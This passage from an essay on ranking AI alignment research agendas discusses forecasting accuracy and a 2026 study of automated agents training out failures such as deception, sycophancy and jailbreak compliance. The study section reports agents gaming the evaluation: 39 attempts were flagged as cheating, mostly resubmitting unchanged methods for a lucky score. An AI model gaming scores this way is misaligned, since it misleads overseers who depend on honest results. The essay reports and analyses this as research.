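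With so few pairs, the true accuracy could be anywhere from about 35 to 63 percent, but it is very unlikely to be 75. Wen and colleagues also picked the best researcher on each topic after the fact, and these five were right 60 percent of the time. That is no evidence of skill, because the best of five people flipping coins on nine questions would get about 69 percent right on average. Individual answers matched the majority 75 percent of the time, which is not much more than the 69 percent that coin flips would produce.

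The researchers spent only nine minutes on each answer, and the 45 pairs were meant to be difficult. Two methods in the same paper may also differ much less than two research agendas. A funder may therefore rank agendas better than these researchers ranked methods, particularly when one agenda is clearly weak.

Wen and colleagues trained a language model on 6,000 earlier pairs. It was right 64 percent of the time on the same 45 pairs, 77 percent on the full test of 1,585, and 64 percent on unpublished projects. *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) extends the approach to pairs from public leaderboards and describes their outcomes as very hard to predict. A funder can't train a model this way to compare agendas, because there aren't thousands of past agendas with known results.

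### Forecasts of AI progress

The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts. In late 2025 its median expert predicted that the best AI model would solve 14 percent of a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so the gap between 14 and 33 percent is about three problems. However, the institute had already found that experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

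The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* finds that subject experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate overall on 38 questions from 2022 about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* reports that both groups raised their expectations of AI's impact in just the nine months before the survey of April and May 2026.

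Underestimating AI progress can put agendas in the wrong order when the agendas take different amounts of time to produce results. If one needs ten years and another needs two, faster progress leaves less time for the slow one. A funder who ranked agendas in 2025 using the median forecast may have valued slow work too highly.

AI models could soon supply cheap forecasts as well. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (2026) reports that the best models are now about as accurate as superforecasters on its test. A funder could ask several models to rank proposals and compare their rankings with its reviewers', but accuracy on that test doesn't show that the models can rank agendas.

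### Automated researchers and 28 humans

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a study at Anthropic, comes closest to measuring the return on alignment research. It covered ten known failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and compliance with jailbreaks. For each failure, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 looked for ways to train it out of a small open model. The agents read the literature, proposed a method, trained the model for about half an hour on one processor and saw the score, then tried again for up to 48 hours.

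A method's score is how much of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one it closes, averaged over three to five benchmarks. Methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities were excluded. Anthropic reports that the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. Chen and colleagues also tested them on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and the top method for each failure beat the untrained model.

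For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each had up to eight hours to propose a method. Their 30 ideas covered seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, the best of the agents' roughly 150 attempts closed 85 percent of the gap, while six researchers closed 20 percent on average. The agents' method was only 20 percent better than the best human proposal. The researchers also couldn't see their results and improve their ideas, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison.

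An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, and a researcher cost $150 an hour. Five agents working for 48 hours would cost $960, excluding the processors. A return based on that cost, such as 85 percent of the deception gap per thousand dollars, can't serve as the expected return of an agenda.

The score measures behaviour on benchmarks, and nobody knows how much a better score lowers the probability of a catastrophe. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks. The winning scores are also too high on average, because each is the best of many noisy results. Of 1,601 attempts, Chen and colleagues flagged 39 as cheating, and in 26 of these an agent had resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance.

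The study also covers only one kind of work. Almost all the proposals for a given failure used the same approach. For sycophancy, 98 percent trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers. This is close to iterative alignment, so the results can't be used to compare it with control or debate. The agents also needed a benchmark to measure whether a method had worked. In debate research, people would have to judge the results themselves and might miss errors, and Chen and colleagues warn that their findings may not carry over to such work.

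Returns may also fall as the easier failures run out. Some harder failures may appear only when an AI system works by itself for days, so each experiment would take much longer than half an hour. As this kind of research becomes cheaper, a funder can add less by paying for more of it.

The study is more informative about how agendas affect one another. Agents that had only one benchmark to optimize found methods that did not work well elsewhere, so the search depends on having several good benchmarks. Research on evaluations therefore makes iterative alignment more valuable, and a planner could represent this as a positive interaction term for the pair.

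Chen and colleagues also offer some evidence on rankings. They started 30 runs from one of the human ideas and let the agents choose their own direction in 30 others. The two groups did about equally well, so the experienced researchers' choices added nothing measurable here, although the agents in every run had read the same literature and could abandon a human idea they started from.

### What a funder could record now

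A funder can test how well its reviewers rank projects. Before it makes grants, it could pair up proposals and ask each reviewer which one is more likely to reach a stated result by a stated date, and how confident they are. For an interpretability project, the result might be that a lie detector built for one model also works on another company's model. Someone other than the grantee should check the result.

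The UK's Alignment Project chose 60 projects, which form 30 separate pairs. If reviewers were right about 18 of them, their true accuracy would probably lie between 42 and 75 percent, so the funder would have little reason to back its favourites heavily. The funder should also follow the proposals it rejects, since some will go ahead with other money. Otherwise it will only compare projects its reviewers already liked.

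To learn how the grants are correlated, the funder could write down the main assumptions behind each grant and the probability that reviewers give each assumption. When a project fails, the funder could record whether a false assumption caused the failure and which other grants depend on that assumption. Reviewers should also state their own field, so that the funder can check whether they overrate it.

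Applicants could say what they would deliver with half the money and with double the money, as teams at SmithKline Beecham had to. Their answers would indicate how quickly returns diminish, which matters as much as the correlation in the calculation above. To check for exaggeration, the funder could give some applicants the smaller amount and compare their results with their predictions.
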